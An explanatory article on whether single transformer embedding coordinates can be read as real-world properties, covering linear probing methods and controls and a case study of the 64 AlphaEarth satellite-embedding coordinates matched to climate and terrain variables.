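# Can the dimensions of transformer embeddings be read as real-world properties? What probing shows

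## What an embedding coordinate is and what a linear probe measures

A transformer is a kind of neural network that underlies today's language models and many models of images, medical records and sensor data. It represents each input, such as a word, a patient or a patch of land, as a list of numbers called an embedding. The list may hold a few dozen numbers or several thousand, and each one is a coordinate (many papers say "dimension"). Nobody assigns the coordinates a meaning in advance. Training adjusts the network's weights to improve its predictions, and the coordinates' values result from those weights. Researchers have asked whether people can read these numbers, singly or in combination, as properties of the world such as a person's age or a region's temperature. They compare embeddings with ground truth, meaning values of the property that they know independently. Their usual tool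 is the linear probe, a simple regression or classifier trained to predict the property from the embedding without changing the network.

### How a transformer builds an embedding

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token in the vocabulary has its own row in a table of learned numbers called the embedding matrix, and the model starts from the rows for the tokens in the text (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). At this stage, "bank" has the same row whether the sentence is about a river or a loan.

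The layers then change it. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part (an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the numbers of each token separately. The layer adds both results to the embedding it received. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the outcome as a sum:

h_ℓ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

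Here h₀ is the starting row and h_ℓ is the embedding after layer ℓ. Since every step is an addition, the embedding has the same length at every layer. The 30th coordinate after layer 20 is the 30th coordinate of the starting row plus forty contributions. A token therefore has a different embedding at each layer, and a finding about one layer may not hold at the next.

Models of data other than text differ mainly in how they turn the input into initial embeddings. An image model computes them from small squares of the picture, and a patient-record model may look them up in a table with one row for each diagnosis code. To get a single embedding for a whole text or patient, researchers usually take the embedding at the last position or average the embeddings at all positions.

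### Coordinates and directions

A direction is a fixed weighted combination of coordinates. The value of an embedding e along a direction w is the sum of e's coordinates, each multiplied by its weight: w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w_d e_d, where d is the number of coordinates. Most directions mix many coordinates, but a single coordinate is also a direction. The 30th coordinate, for example, is the direction with weight 1 in the 30th place and 0 everywhere else.

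A case with two coordinates shows why the difference matters. Suppose a model of people responds to only two properties, age a and body mass b. Both are standardised, so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and they are independent of each other. Suppose training happened to produce these coordinates:

e₁ = (a + b)/√2  and  e₂ = (a − b)/√2

Each coordinate correlates with age at 1/√2, or about 0.71. Half of the variance in e₁ is body mass, so it would be wrong to label it "the age coordinate", though someone who scanned the coordinates for age might well do so because the correlation is high. For example, a person who is one standard deviation older than average and half a standard deviation heavier has e₁ = 1.06, and so does a person of exactly average age who is one and a half standard deviations heavier.

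But the embedding holds age without any loss. A probe with weights (1/√2, 1/√2) computes (e₁ + e₂)/√2, which cancels the body-mass terms and leaves a. For the two people above, it gives the correct values, 1 and 0. The weights (1/√2, −1/√2) recover body mass in the same way.

If we turn the axes by 45°, the first new coordinate is (e₁ + e₂)/√2, which is a. The second is −b, so we flip that axis to get b. Each coordinate is now exactly one property, although the points themselves haven't moved and the two people are still √2 apart. Any weighted sum of the old coordinates can be written as a weighted sum of the new ones by transforming the weights in the same way, so the best linear probe for age scores the same in both.

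That also holds for the standard probe, ridge regression (set out below), which penalises the sum of the squared weights. A rotation does not change that sum. *On Ridge Estimation in High-dimensional Rotationally Sparse Linear Regression* (2024) states the general result that rotating the inputs does not change ridge prediction errors. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) proves a similar result for a logistic classifier trained by gradient flow from zero weights. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights behaves differently, as *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) points out. In the example, the age probe's penalty would be 1.41 before the rotation and 1 after it, so sparse probes of this kind do depend on where the axes lie. Principal components, the directions along which a set of embeddings varies most, would not help here,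 because e₁ and e₂ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the variance is the same in every direction.

A good ridge score is therefore no evidence about single coordinates. Ferrando and colleagues similarly note that when two successive steps in a network are both linear, one can rotate the numbers between them and undo the rotation in the second step without changing the output. Steps that treat each number separately remove this freedom. A network may also hold more properties than it has coordinates, which is called superposition, and then the properties cannot have one coordinate each. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, conclude that nothing guarantees a one-to-one match between single units and properties. Any such match has to be shown case by case.

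### The probe and its scores

Take n items with known values of the property. Put their embeddings in a matrix A with n rows and d columns, and the known values in a list y. Ridge regression chooses the weights w that make the following as small as possible:

‖y − Aw‖² + λ‖w‖²

The solution is w = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀy, where I is the identity matrix. The first term of the objective is the squared error of the predictions, and the second is a penalty on large weights, whose strength is set by λ. With thousands of coordinates and only hundreds of items, a regression without the penalty could reproduce every training value, including the noise, and then fail on new items. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) uses this formula to probe for locations and dates. It chooses λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits the probe on all training items but one, predicts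 the missing one, and repeats this for each item. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) does the same over twenty or more candidate values of λ, and computes every standardisation on the training items alone so that information about the test items doesn't leak in.

In the age example, with 1,000 people and λ = 100, the formula gives weights that are very nearly 1000/1100 of the correct ones. Their direction is correct, but the predictions are about 9% too close to the average. For a yes-or-no property, researchers usually replace ridge with logistic regression, which passes the same kind of weighted sum through a function that turns it into a probability.

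R², one of three scores that recur in this literature, is the share of the property's variance that the prediction accounts for. It equals one minus the ratio of the summed squared prediction errors to the summed squared deviations from the mean. It is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe no better than guessing the mean, and it can fall below 0 on new items. R² also depends on how much the property varies in the sample. If errors in predicting age have a standard deviation of 8 years, R² is 0.78 among people whose ages have a standard deviation of 17 years, but only 0.36 among people whose ages have a standard deviation of 10 years.

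Rank correlation measures only how well the predictions preserve the order of the items. A probe that overestimates every age by exactly 20 years has a perfect rank correlation of 1 but, in a population with a standard deviation of 15 years, an R² of −0.78. For yes-or-no properties, AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

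Probing began in 2015, when researchers trained classifiers on word embeddings to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, named the method, applied it to every layer of image networks, and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. Later work questioned what probes measure. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed that a probe could score well by memorising, and Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, collected the objections to the method. One objection, which no control removes, is that a researcher has to pick the property beforehand, so probing can miss properties nobody thought to look for.

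### What the controls rule out

A property is decodable if a probe predicts it for items outside the probe's training data. Four controls help explain what produces the probe's score on those items.

The shuffled control runs the same probe on scrambled property values to check whether it could have reached its score without any real link between embedding and property, by memorising or through a fault in the procedure. Hewitt and Liang built a stricter version for parts of speech, in which each word was given a random tag and kept it wherever it recurred. On ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The hidden layer therefore added 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones, which suggests that it mainly helped the probe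 memorise. This is the main argument for keeping probes linear.

The untrained control runs the same probe on the same network with random weights, to test whether the probe's score depends on what the network learned. Even random layers can improve a probe's score. Alain and Bengio found that the layers of an untrained digit-recognition network cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%. Some researchers subtract the untrained score from the trained one, which can change the conclusion. *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (2025) found that, after this subtraction, the advantage of trained networks in predicting people's reading times and brain scans shrank as the networks grew.

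A simple baseline gives the probe a much cruder representation of the same inputs, such as counts of letter sequences. If the probe does better with the embedding, the embedding adds something to surface cues. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) computes such baselines for place names, where a borough's name or a number in the string can reveal the location.

The held-out group test keeps whole groups, such as continents, donors or hospitals, out of the probe's training data. This rules out a probe that only identifies the group and returns its average. For a model of social reasoning, the groups might be types of situation, and *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) holds out entire scenario types for this purpose. The test is meant to catch confounders, which are other things that vary with the property and let a probe succeed without measuring it, but it catches only those that differ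 between groups. If older patients take more medicines in every hospital, a probe that counts medicines will still pass the test as a probe for age.

### Stated, computable and inferable properties

How informative a decoding result is depends on how the property relates to the input. A medical record may state that the patient is 67, or it may give a date of birth and a date of visit, from which the age can be computed. A week of wrist movement data doesn't contain the person's age, but age can be inferred from it to some degree because older people move differently.

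If each layer depends only on the one before it, a later layer can hold no more information about the input than an earlier one, so a probe cannot reveal new information in a deep layer. Layers can differ, however, in how easy that information is to extract. Alain and Bengio give the example of a photograph of a lion printed as hexadecimal code, which contains the lion but not in a form a person could quickly recognize.

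When a property is stated in the input, a good probe score shows that the network has retained its value. This matters for privacy but is otherwise a modest finding.

When a property can be computed from the input, the question is whether the network computed it or the probe did. In an unusually clean test of this, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (*Decodable but Not Actionable*, 2026) gave eight language models text descriptions of engineering sketches, with the geometric constraints deleted, and probed for two properties that can be computed from the coordinates in the text. They scored the probes by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights all classes equally.

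The first property was the relation between two elements, such as parallel or tangent, with eight options and a chance level of 0.125. Linear probes on the embeddings scored 0.678 to 0.720, which was 0.174 to 0.220 higher than probes on the same networks with random weights. On the raw input numbers, a linear classifier scored 0.372 and a non-linear one about 0.70. The input therefore already contained the information, and training made it readable by a linear probe.

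The second property was whether the whole sketch was under-, well- or over-constrained. Probes scored 0.718 to 0.739, but untrained networks scored 0.676 to 0.690, and a non-linear classifier on the raw numbers again reached about 0.70. Most of the probes' score therefore doesn't come from what the models learned. Without these controls, the result would have looked at least as good as the first.

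Predicting an inferable property requires knowledge from outside the input. The name of a city does not contain its latitude, so a probe that correctly places cities it was not trained on is using either information the network learned in training or hints in the spelling. The accuracy of such predictions is also limited. Wrist movements do not determine age, so no network or probe could recover age exactly from them. An R² of 0.6 may therefore be poor for a stated property but close to the maximum for an inferable one. Confounders are most harmful for inferable properties, because the probe can only use correlates.

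### Four claims and the evidence each needs

The claim "the model represents age" can mean at least four things. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that such a claim is well defined only for a given model, layer, property and dataset. A probe's accuracy can depend on exactly how the property is defined. In a network trained on moves of the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white pieces were right 62–75% of the time, while probes for "mine" and "yours" on the same board reached 99%.

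Showing that a property is **decodable** requires a probe that scores better on unseen items than the shuffled, untrained and simple baselines, and preferably one that also scores well on held-out groups. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, distinguishes weak from strong decodability. In the strong form, the same probe still works without retraining after the researchers change the inputs in ways that change the property. A low score is less conclusive than a high one, because the property may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

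Saying that a property lies along one direction means that a non-linear probe predicts it no better than a linear one, and that the linear probe's weights also work on new data. Finding a direction proves little by itself, because every linear probe for a single number returns one. Some properties need more than one direction. Lee and colleagues list language models that represent the days of the week as a circle, which takes two directions, and numbers as a spiral. They also report that a direction's success can depend on the test set. GloVe word embeddings solved 75% of one set of analogies (king to queen as man to woman) by adding and subtracting embeddings, but under 30% of a larger set.

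**It is one coordinate.** This claim requires a single coordinate to predict the property about as well as the full probe does, on data that wasn't used to choose the coordinate. Separate data is needed because, among 4,096 coordinates with no link to a property, the best will still correlate with it at between 0.35 and 0.4 in a sample of 100 items. The coordinate also has to vary with little else. Testing that requires a regression in the opposite direction, from properties to embedding, which *Beyond Decodability* (2026) calls an encoding probe. In the worked example, it would show that e₁ is half age and half body mass.

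To show that the model uses a direction, one has to intervene by changing the embedding along that direction and checking whether the output changes as it should. No probe score, however high, can establish this. The intervention can add a multiple of the direction or remove the direction entirely. Barez and colleagues give the formula for removal, h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w, which subtracts the component of the embedding h that lies along w. Applied to the age direction in the example, it leaves (b/√2, −b/√2), which removes age and keeps body mass intact.

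That result depends on age and body mass being independent. If they correlate at 0.5, the same removal leaves body mass in place, and a new probe can predict age from it with an R² of 0.25. Removing a single direction is therefore not a test of necessity, as the full title of *Refit the Probe* (2026) states. If the output stays the same after a removal, the model may not use the property, or it may have relied on another copy of it. A changed output is better evidence, though the edit may also have disturbed other properties.

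Experiments of this kind have had mixed results. Belinkov describes one in which edits guided by a probe improved a language model's grammar on sentences designed to test it, and another in which removing highly decodable properties did not necessarily harm the model's predictions much. When Liang and colleagues asked the models directly for the relation between two elements, the answers scored 0.028 to 0.344, on items where probes scored 0.683 to 0.725. In three of the models, pushing the embeddings from one relation towards another did not reliably change the answers. Fine-tuning those three on 400 labelled pairs improved the answers substantially.

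## Matching the 64 coordinates of a satellite embedding to climate and terrain

AlphaEarth Foundations is a Google DeepMind model that turns a year of satellite observations into 64 numbers for every 10-metre square of land. Google publishes these embeddings for each year from 2017 to 2024 and labels the coordinates A00 to A63. Anyone can compare them with maps of rainfall, temperature or elevation, so they are a convenient first case for testing whether single coordinates have meanings. Researchers have done this for the United States, Morocco and the United Kingdom, and one study compiled the matches into a dictionary that lists A57 as rainfall, for example. The 64 coordinates together predict many properties very well, but single coordinates do much worse, and most of them could be labelled with any of several properties.

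### How AlphaEarth produces its coordinates

AlphaEarth is only partly a transformer. *AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which each block runs three operations in parallel: self-attention across positions in the image, as in an image transformer; self-attention across dates; and 3×3 convolutions, which combine each pixel with its immediate neighbours and preserve fine detail. A final step summarises the chosen period, usually a year, into one embedding per pixel.

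The encoder receives optical images from the Sentinel-2 and Landsat satellites, thermal images from Landsat and radar images from Sentinel-1, but no geographic coordinates. During training, small decoder networks learn to reconstruct data from the embedding. Some of this data comes from the same satellites, but the encoder doesn't receive the rest: elevation, monthly temperature and rainfall, laser measurements of vegetation height, and a land-cover map of the United States.

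Every embedding lies on a sphere of radius 1, so the squares of its 64 coordinates sum to 1. A typical coordinate is about 0.125 in size, has no unit, and can grow only if others shrink. The rest of the training objective compares whole embeddings by their dot products to spread them over the sphere, keep them stable when some images are missing, and match them to text about the same place. Rotating all the embeddings together would leave those dot products unchanged, and the decoders could learn to undo the rotation. So the objective, as described, does not favor aligning any coordinate with a single property, much as in the earlier example of age and body mass.

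Google's paper labels the coordinates in one of its maps "arbitrary axes". *Mapping Tomato Cropping Systems in California Using AlphaEarth Geospatial Embeddings* (2026), which cites that paper, advises users to read the 64 bands together rather than as separate physical measurements.

### A dictionary of coordinates for the United States

Rahman (2026), in *Physically Interpretable AlphaEarth Foundation Model Embeddings Enable LLM-Based Land Surface Intelligence*, made the largest attempt to match the coordinates to environmental properties. Rahman sampled the embeddings on a grid with points about 2.75 km apart across the contiguous United States for each year from 2017 to 2023, which gave 12.1 million samples, or about 1.7 million per year. Each sample also had values for 26 environmental variables covering terrain, soil, vegetation, temperature, rainfall, hydrology and human settlement.

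Rahman matched coordinates to variables in three ways:

- The first was the rank correlation between each coordinate and each variable, computed on a million samples. The variable with the strongest correlation became the coordinate's label.
- The second was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, trained to predict each variable from all 64 coordinates. Scrambling one coordinate at a time and measuring how much the predictions worsened gave its importance.
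- The third was a small transformer trained to predict all 26 variables at once. Here a coordinate's importance was how strongly the output responded to small changes in it.

Of the 64 coordinates, 34 have an absolute correlation above 0.5 with at least one variable, and six have one above 0.7. A57 correlates with annual rainfall at 0.78, A40 with daytime surface temperature at 0.78, and A26 with tree cover at −0.74.

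Predictions from all 64 coordinates are better still. The random forest reached an R² above 0.90 for 12 of the 26 variables, and the transformer for 14. The transformer scored 0.99 for dew point, 0.98 for mean air temperature and 0.92 for annual rainfall. Both probes are non-linear, so the scores show that the properties can be decoded from the embeddings, but not that each lies along one direction. The study reports no simple baseline. Latitude, longitude and elevation alone would predict much of the variation in temperature across the United States, so it is unclear how much the embeddings add.

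The three methods rarely give a coordinate the same label. Rahman writes in the abstract that the strongest matches converge across all three, but the results list no coordinate that all three labeled the same way. Rank correlation and the random forest gave the same label to 11 of the 64 coordinates and different labels to the other 53. If each method had drawn its labels evenly at random from 26 variables, they would be expected to agree on only two or three. The 11 include the coordinates with the strongest correlations, such as A57 and A40.

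The main reason is probably that the variables are correlated with each other. A57 correlates with rainfall at 0.78, but also with leaf area at 0.76, dew point at 0.74 and elevation at −0.70. A40's correlations with soil organic carbon and daytime temperature are equally strong but opposite in sign. When the top candidates are this close, a small change of method is enough to change which variable ranks first.

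#### Tests on held-out blocks and across years

Neighbouring places resemble each other, so a probe tested on random samples can score well just because it was trained on places a few kilometres away. To prevent this, Rahman divided the country into 2° by 2° blocks, roughly 220 km from north to south, and kept whole blocks out of the probe's training. The transformer's R² fell by only 0.017 on average. The largest drops were 0.083 for runoff and 0.066 for rainfall in the wettest month.

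Testing the probe on held-out 2° blocks is a real held-out group test, but a fairly mild one. Every point in a block is within about 100 km of the next block, which was probably in the training set, and temperature changes smoothly over such distances. Leaving out the whole Pacific Northwest would be a harder test. Also, although the probe had not seen the held-out blocks, AlphaEarth itself trained on sites all over the world, so it may have learned to recognise the landscapes in those blocks and associate them with their climate.

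The matches were also stable over time. Rahman correlated each coordinate with the 26 variables separately for each year. The average correlation between two years' sets of results was 0.963, and only A06 and A63 fell below 0.80. However, at least nine of the 26 variables, including all the terrain and soil variables, have the same values every year, and Arizona is drier than Louisiana in all seven years. The result therefore shows mainly that Google's yearly embeddings are consistent with each other. The study doesn't report whether A57 rises at a given place in a wet year, which would test whether it follows rainfall.

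### One coordinate compared with all 64

In *Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings*, El Moussaoui, El Hachimi and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe on Moroccan farmland, which allows a cleaner comparison between single coordinates and directions. They took fields that survey teams had mapped in six farming areas. For each field, they had 36 months of optical and radar satellite measurements covering 34 variables. They reduced each variable to eight statistics, such as its mean, range and time of peak, and tried to predict all 272 statistics from the embedding with ridge regression and with a random forest.

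With two numerically unstable variables excluded, ridge regression was the better probe for the means in 30 of 32 cases, and the median R² on held-out fields was 0.89. Non-linear decoding did not improve the predictions in most cases, which is good evidence that the means each lie along a single direction, at least in this sample of farmland.

Those directions are not coordinates, however. A30 is the coordinate that best matches mean reflectance in shortwave infrared, a band sensitive to water in leaves and soil, with a rank correlation of 0.60. Squaring a rank correlation gives a rough equivalent of R², so A30 alone accounts for something like 36% of the variance, while the probe on all 64 coordinates has an R² of 0.93. The table compares other properties in the same way, with the US figures taken from Rahman's transformer.

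| Property | Matched coordinate | Rank correlation | Its square | R² from all 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortwave infrared, Morocco | A30 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Moisture index, Morocco | A38 | −0.72 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Bare soil index, Morocco | A38 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Vegetation greenness, Morocco | A49 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Radar return from the canopy, Morocco | A25 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
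| Annual rainfall, United States | A57 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Mean air temperature, United States | A50 | −0.70 | 0.49 | 0.98 |

The greenness figure is for NDVI, a standard vegetation index, measured by Landsat. For NDVI from Sentinel-2, the results table in El Moussaoui and colleagues lists an R² of 0.20. This is almost certainly a misprint, since the text gives 0.90 twice and the Landsat version scored 0.91.

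A38 appears twice in the table, as a match for moisture and for bare soil. The two indices use nearly the same measurements with opposite signs. The moisture index is (NIR − SWIR)/(NIR + SWIR), where NIR is near-infrared and SWIR is shortwave infrared reflectance. The bare soil index subtracts NIR and blue from SWIR and red, and divides by the sum of all four. A green field with reflectances of 0.05 in blue, 0.08 in red, 0.30 in NIR and 0.20 in SWIR has a moisture index of 0.20 and a bare soil index of −0.11. For dry ground with reflectances of 0.10, 0.22, 0.30 and 0.38 in the same bands, the indices are −0.12 and 0.20. Any coordinate that correlates with one index will therefore correlate with the other in the opposite direction, so "moisture" and "bare soil" are equally good names for A38. Deciding between them would require many fields where the two indices don't move in opposite directions,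 such as fields of wet bare soil.

El Moussaoui and colleagues draw the same conclusion and treat such matches as statistical associations. They also found that the embeddings contain little information about when a variable peaks, with a median R² of only 0.20 for predicting the month. For Sentinel-2 NDVI, R² was 0.90 for the mean and 0.23 for the time of the peak. This is surprising, because Brown and colleagues wanted the embeddings to distinguish fields where farmers planted the same crop at different times. Part of the shortfall may come from the test, which looked for the peak across 36 months while each embedding covers one year.

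In *NeurEO*, van der Plas, Bakermans and Athanasiadis (2026) used an encoding probe to predict the embeddings of 100 sites in the United Kingdom from elevation and the shares of nine land-cover classes. On average, these ten properties explained 46% of the variance in the embedding. The remaining variance comes from something else or from non-linear functions of the same properties.

The same study averaged the maps of each property around every pixel, weighting each pixel by its coordinate value. This reveals patterns that pixel-by-pixel correlations miss. Coordinate 47 is high over water, but it is also positive along the northern edges of woodland and negative along the southern edges. An analyst who correlated it only with land cover might have labelled it "water" and missed the pattern at woodland edges.

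### Directions that change from region to region

If A57 represents rainfall, it should do so everywhere, as should any direction that a probe finds for rainfall. But the coordinates' meanings may vary by region. In the United States, Rahman's random forest relied most on A57 and A48 to predict NDVI, while in Morocco A49 correlated most closely with NDVI. This comparison is only suggestive because the two studies differ in method and range of landscapes.

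Rahman, Barrett and Last (2026), in *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning*, tested the question on the same 12.1 million US samples, first by comparing principal components. Nationally, the first component accounts for 17.6% of the variance and follows moisture and vegetation. They then repeated the analysis at 10,000 locations, each time using the 100 nearest sample points, which span an area 25 to 50 km across. The average absolute cosine between the local and national first components was 0.17 (an angle of about 80°), where a cosine of 1 would mean the same axis.

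The paper gives 0.125 as the alignment expected from random directions in 64 dimensions. Its formula, √(2/(64π)), equals about 0.10, so the measured alignment is a little further above chance than the paper suggests, but still very low. Enlarging the neighbourhoods to 2,000 points raised it only to 0.21.

This result alone is weak evidence against a dictionary. Rainfall barely changes within 30 km, so nearby points may differ mainly in whether they are forest or field. The local and national components would then differ even if each property had the same direction everywhere.

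Their second test compares local and national directions for the same property. They trained ridge probes on the whole country and on the 100 points nearest to each of 500 locations, then measured the cosine between the local and national weights. The cosine was 0.14 for rainfall, 0.21 for temperature, 0.28 for a vegetation index and 0.36 for elevation, compared with 0.10 expected by chance. By this measure, the local rainfall directions are almost unrelated to the national one.

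One reason to doubt that the meaning of the embedding changes that much is noise. Each local probe estimates 64 weights from 100 points. Without a penalty, such a regression would reach an average R² of about 0.65 even if the property were random, so the weights could be quite unstable. Even two probes trained on different points from the same neighbourhood might disagree, and the study reports no test of this.

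The other reason is confounding. Rainfall may vary with altitude within one valley and with distance from the sea near a coast. A local probe will learn whichever pattern holds in its area, even if a better direction for rainfall exists nationally. The paper offers a similar explanation as an alternative to its view that the embedding space is curved.

Single national directions work well by the usual standard. The national ridge probes had R² values from 0.84 for rainfall to 0.98 for elevation. They could still perform poorly within a small area, because R² measures error relative to the variation across the whole country. If elevation across the country has a standard deviation of 700 metres, an R² of 0.98 leaves errors of about 100 metres, which is as much as the total elevation range of many places on the plains. The national direction could reliably separate Colorado from Florida and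 still be useless for comparing two nearby farms. Scoring the national probe within each neighbourhood would show whether this happens.

#### Vector arithmetic

Rahman and colleagues also tried to use directions to edit embeddings, as people have done with word embeddings. In one experiment, they moved a location's embedding along the direction for a property and checked whether the nearest real embedding belonged to a wetter or hotter place. In another, they tried to transplant one location's rainfall into the embedding of another. In the third, they tested an analogy by adding the difference between the embeddings of a dry and a wet place to the embedding of a new place, then looking for a wetter version of the new place.

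All three worked poorly. Moving along a national principal component barely beat moving in a random direction. Local components did somewhat better, but they also changed properties that should have stayed the same. The probe directions did worse than the local components, even though the probes predicted the properties well. A step of one standard deviation along a probe direction changed the intended property by 0.007 standard deviations, compared with 0.073 for the local components.

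The size of the step may explain part of the failure. It was measured against the spread among 100 nearby points, which is small on a national scale, so the nearest real embedding may often have been one very close to the start. The experiment also doesn't test whether AlphaEarth uses these directions, because it looks up neighbours in a database and never runs the model. A proper intervention, which none of these studies carried out, would edit the embedding, pass it to AlphaEarth's own decoders and check whether the reconstructed temperature or rainfall changed as intended.

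#### What this means for the dictionary

The dictionary is best read as a list of correlations across the contiguous United States. An entry such as "A57: rainfall" means that wetter parts of the country tend to have higher values of A57. A high value at one place isn't necessarily due to rain, because A57 also rises with leaf area and falls with elevation, and the mix may differ between regions. Rahman and colleagues call the dictionary useful but only locally approximate, and they built separate profiles for six regions. The coordinates that matter most for local variation are A59, A15 and A27 on the Great Plains, but A48, A18 and A11 in the Pacific Northwest.

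Rahman's first study used the dictionary to instruct a language model that answers questions about places, telling it, for example, that higher values of A57 indicate wetter climates. Other language models rated the answers 3.74 out of 5 on average, but the rating partly measured agreement with the dictionary, so it can't show that the dictionary is right. The model that answered the questions also received the actual rainfall and temperature for each place, so it had little need to infer rainfall from A57.

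### Ground truth that overlaps with the training data

A high probe score is less surprising if the network was trained to output the property being probed. AlphaEarth's training targets include air temperature, dew point and rainfall from ERA5-Land, a global climate dataset, and elevation from a European model of the Earth's surface. Rahman took temperature, dew point and rainfall from PRISM, a US climate dataset, and elevation from a NASA radar survey. The datasets differ but describe the same quantities, so training directly rewarded AlphaEarth for making those quantities decodable.

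The next table sorts some of Rahman's variables by their relation to the training data, with the R² of the random forest.

| Variable | Relation to AlphaEarth's training data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Mean air temperature, dew point | Same quantities as training targets, other source | 0.97 |
| Elevation | Same quantity as a training target, other source | 0.96 |
| Annual rainfall | Same quantity as a training target, other source | 0.83 |
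| Daytime surface temperature | Landsat's thermal band is an input and a target | 0.96 |
| NDVI | Computable from bands that are inputs and targets | 0.94 |
| Evapotranspiration | Other variable from a training dataset (ERA5-Land) | 0.90 |
| Soil moisture | Other variable from a training dataset (ERA5-Land) | 0.80 |
| Night-time lights | Not among the training data | 0.58 |
| Population density | Not among the training data | 0.56 |
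| Flow accumulation | Not a target, though derived from elevation | 0.15 |

The scores are generally lower for variables further from the training data. Less overlap with that data could explain this, but population and night-time lights may also be harder to predict because they change abruptly over short distances, and flow accumulation because it depends on land far upstream. Still, the table gives no reason to expect an R² of 0.97 for a climate variable that AlphaEarth was not trained on.

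The temperature and rainfall results are still more interesting than a copy of the input would be, because the encoder sees only images and has to infer the climate from how the land looks. But the overlap means that the network didn't discover temperature on its own while learning to do something else.

In Morocco the overlap is even closer, because the properties were themselves statistics of Sentinel-1, Sentinel-2 and Landsat measurements, and AlphaEarth receives and reconstructs data from all of these satellites. An R² of 0.93 for shortwave infrared therefore mostly shows that the embedding preserves its input well. AlphaEarth uses only the first of the two shortwave infrared bands on each optical satellite, so the second is a partial exception. Its R² was also 0.93, but the two bands are usually similar, so this result goes only slightly beyond the training data.

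Brown and colleagues tested AlphaEarth's embeddings against more independent ground truth. They used either a linear model or nearest neighbours, with at most a few hundred labelled samples per range of values. The embeddings predicted surface emissivity, a measure of how well the ground radiates heat, with an R² of 0.72. A simpler method of summarising satellite images reached 0.69, and models given only position, or position and elevation, stayed at or below 0.5. For evapotranspiration in the western United States, AlphaEarth reached 0.58 and no other method exceeded 0.2.

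The 0.58 is well below Rahman's 0.90 for the same property. Rahman's probe had hundreds of thousands of samples and predicted annual totals, whereas Brown and colleagues predicted monthly values from far fewer samples, so the overlap may not explain the whole gap. Their evapotranspiration data, from the OpenET project, also comes from satellites. Measurements from weather stations, soil samples and river gauges would be a cleaner test than any of these maps.

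### How many coordinates a land-cover class needs

A few of the 64 coordinates provide much of the information needed to identify land-cover classes such as water or cropland. Benavides-Martínez, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *What on Earth Is AlphaEarth?*, ran more than 130,000 experiments around the world. In each, they selected a rectangular region and trained a classifier based on decision trees to separate one class from all others. They ranked the coordinates by how much the classifier relied on them, then retrained it on the top coordinate, the top two, and so on up to 30.

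To reach 98% of their performance with all 64 coordinates, the classifiers needed on average two coordinates for water, four for mangroves, five for built-up land, six for tree cover, eight for cropland, and 12 each for shrubland and for moss or lichen. Twenty coordinates, labelled specialists, each appear in the minimum set for only one class. Another 23 appear in the sets of more than one class, and the remaining 21 appear in none.

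Two coordinates were enough to separate water from land in a typical region, but each experiment ranked the coordinates separately, and the top two weren't always the same. A64, the specialist for water, was among the two coordinates the classifier relied on most in only 14% of the water experiments, though that is over four times the 3% expected by chance. This fits the evidence from the United States that the useful coordinates vary from place to place. It also suggests redundancy, since many different pairs seem able to separate water from land.

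The paper uses the European Space Agency's WorldCover map as ground truth because AlphaEarth did not train on it. But the ground truth is again not fully separate from AlphaEarth, because the agency made the map from Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 images, which are AlphaEarth's main inputs.

The 21 unused coordinates may still carry information. Benavides-Martínez and colleagues number the coordinates from A01 to A64, apparently one higher than Google does. If so, the unused ones include Google's A57 and A48, which have some of the strongest correlations with rainfall and vegetation in Rahman's dictionary. They probably went unused because rainfall differs little within a single region, so a coordinate that separates wet parts of a continent from dry ones does little to distinguish a lake from the field beside it.

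## Single coordinates inside language models

AlphaEarth's coordinates are mixtures, as expected from a training objective that favours no particular axes. The same is expected of transformer language models, because rotating all the embeddings and adjusting the weights to match produces a network that gives exactly the same output for every input. Training breaks this symmetry, so single coordinates could still acquire meanings. In the evidence so far, hundreds of coordinates together identify categories such as animals or countries very well, but each one alone is a weak and ambiguous cue. Neurons, which are separate units unaffected by the rotation, may be easier to interpret, though researchers disagree about how much easier.

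### How to rotate a transformer without changing it

Let R be a rotation matrix, so that RᵀR = I. The following steps produce the rotated network:

1. Multiply every row of the embedding matrix by R, so that each token starts from Rh₀ instead of h₀.
2. Replace each matrix W that reads from the embedding with WRᵀ. Since WRᵀRh = Wh, the attention or feed-forward part receives the same numbers as before.
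3. Replace each matrix V that writes to the embedding with RV. That part now adds RΔ where it used to add Δ.
4. The new embedding is Rh + RΔ = R(h + Δ), which is the old one rotated, so every later layer works in the same way.
5. Replace the output matrix U, which turns the last embedding into a score for each possible next token, with URᵀ. The scores stay the same.

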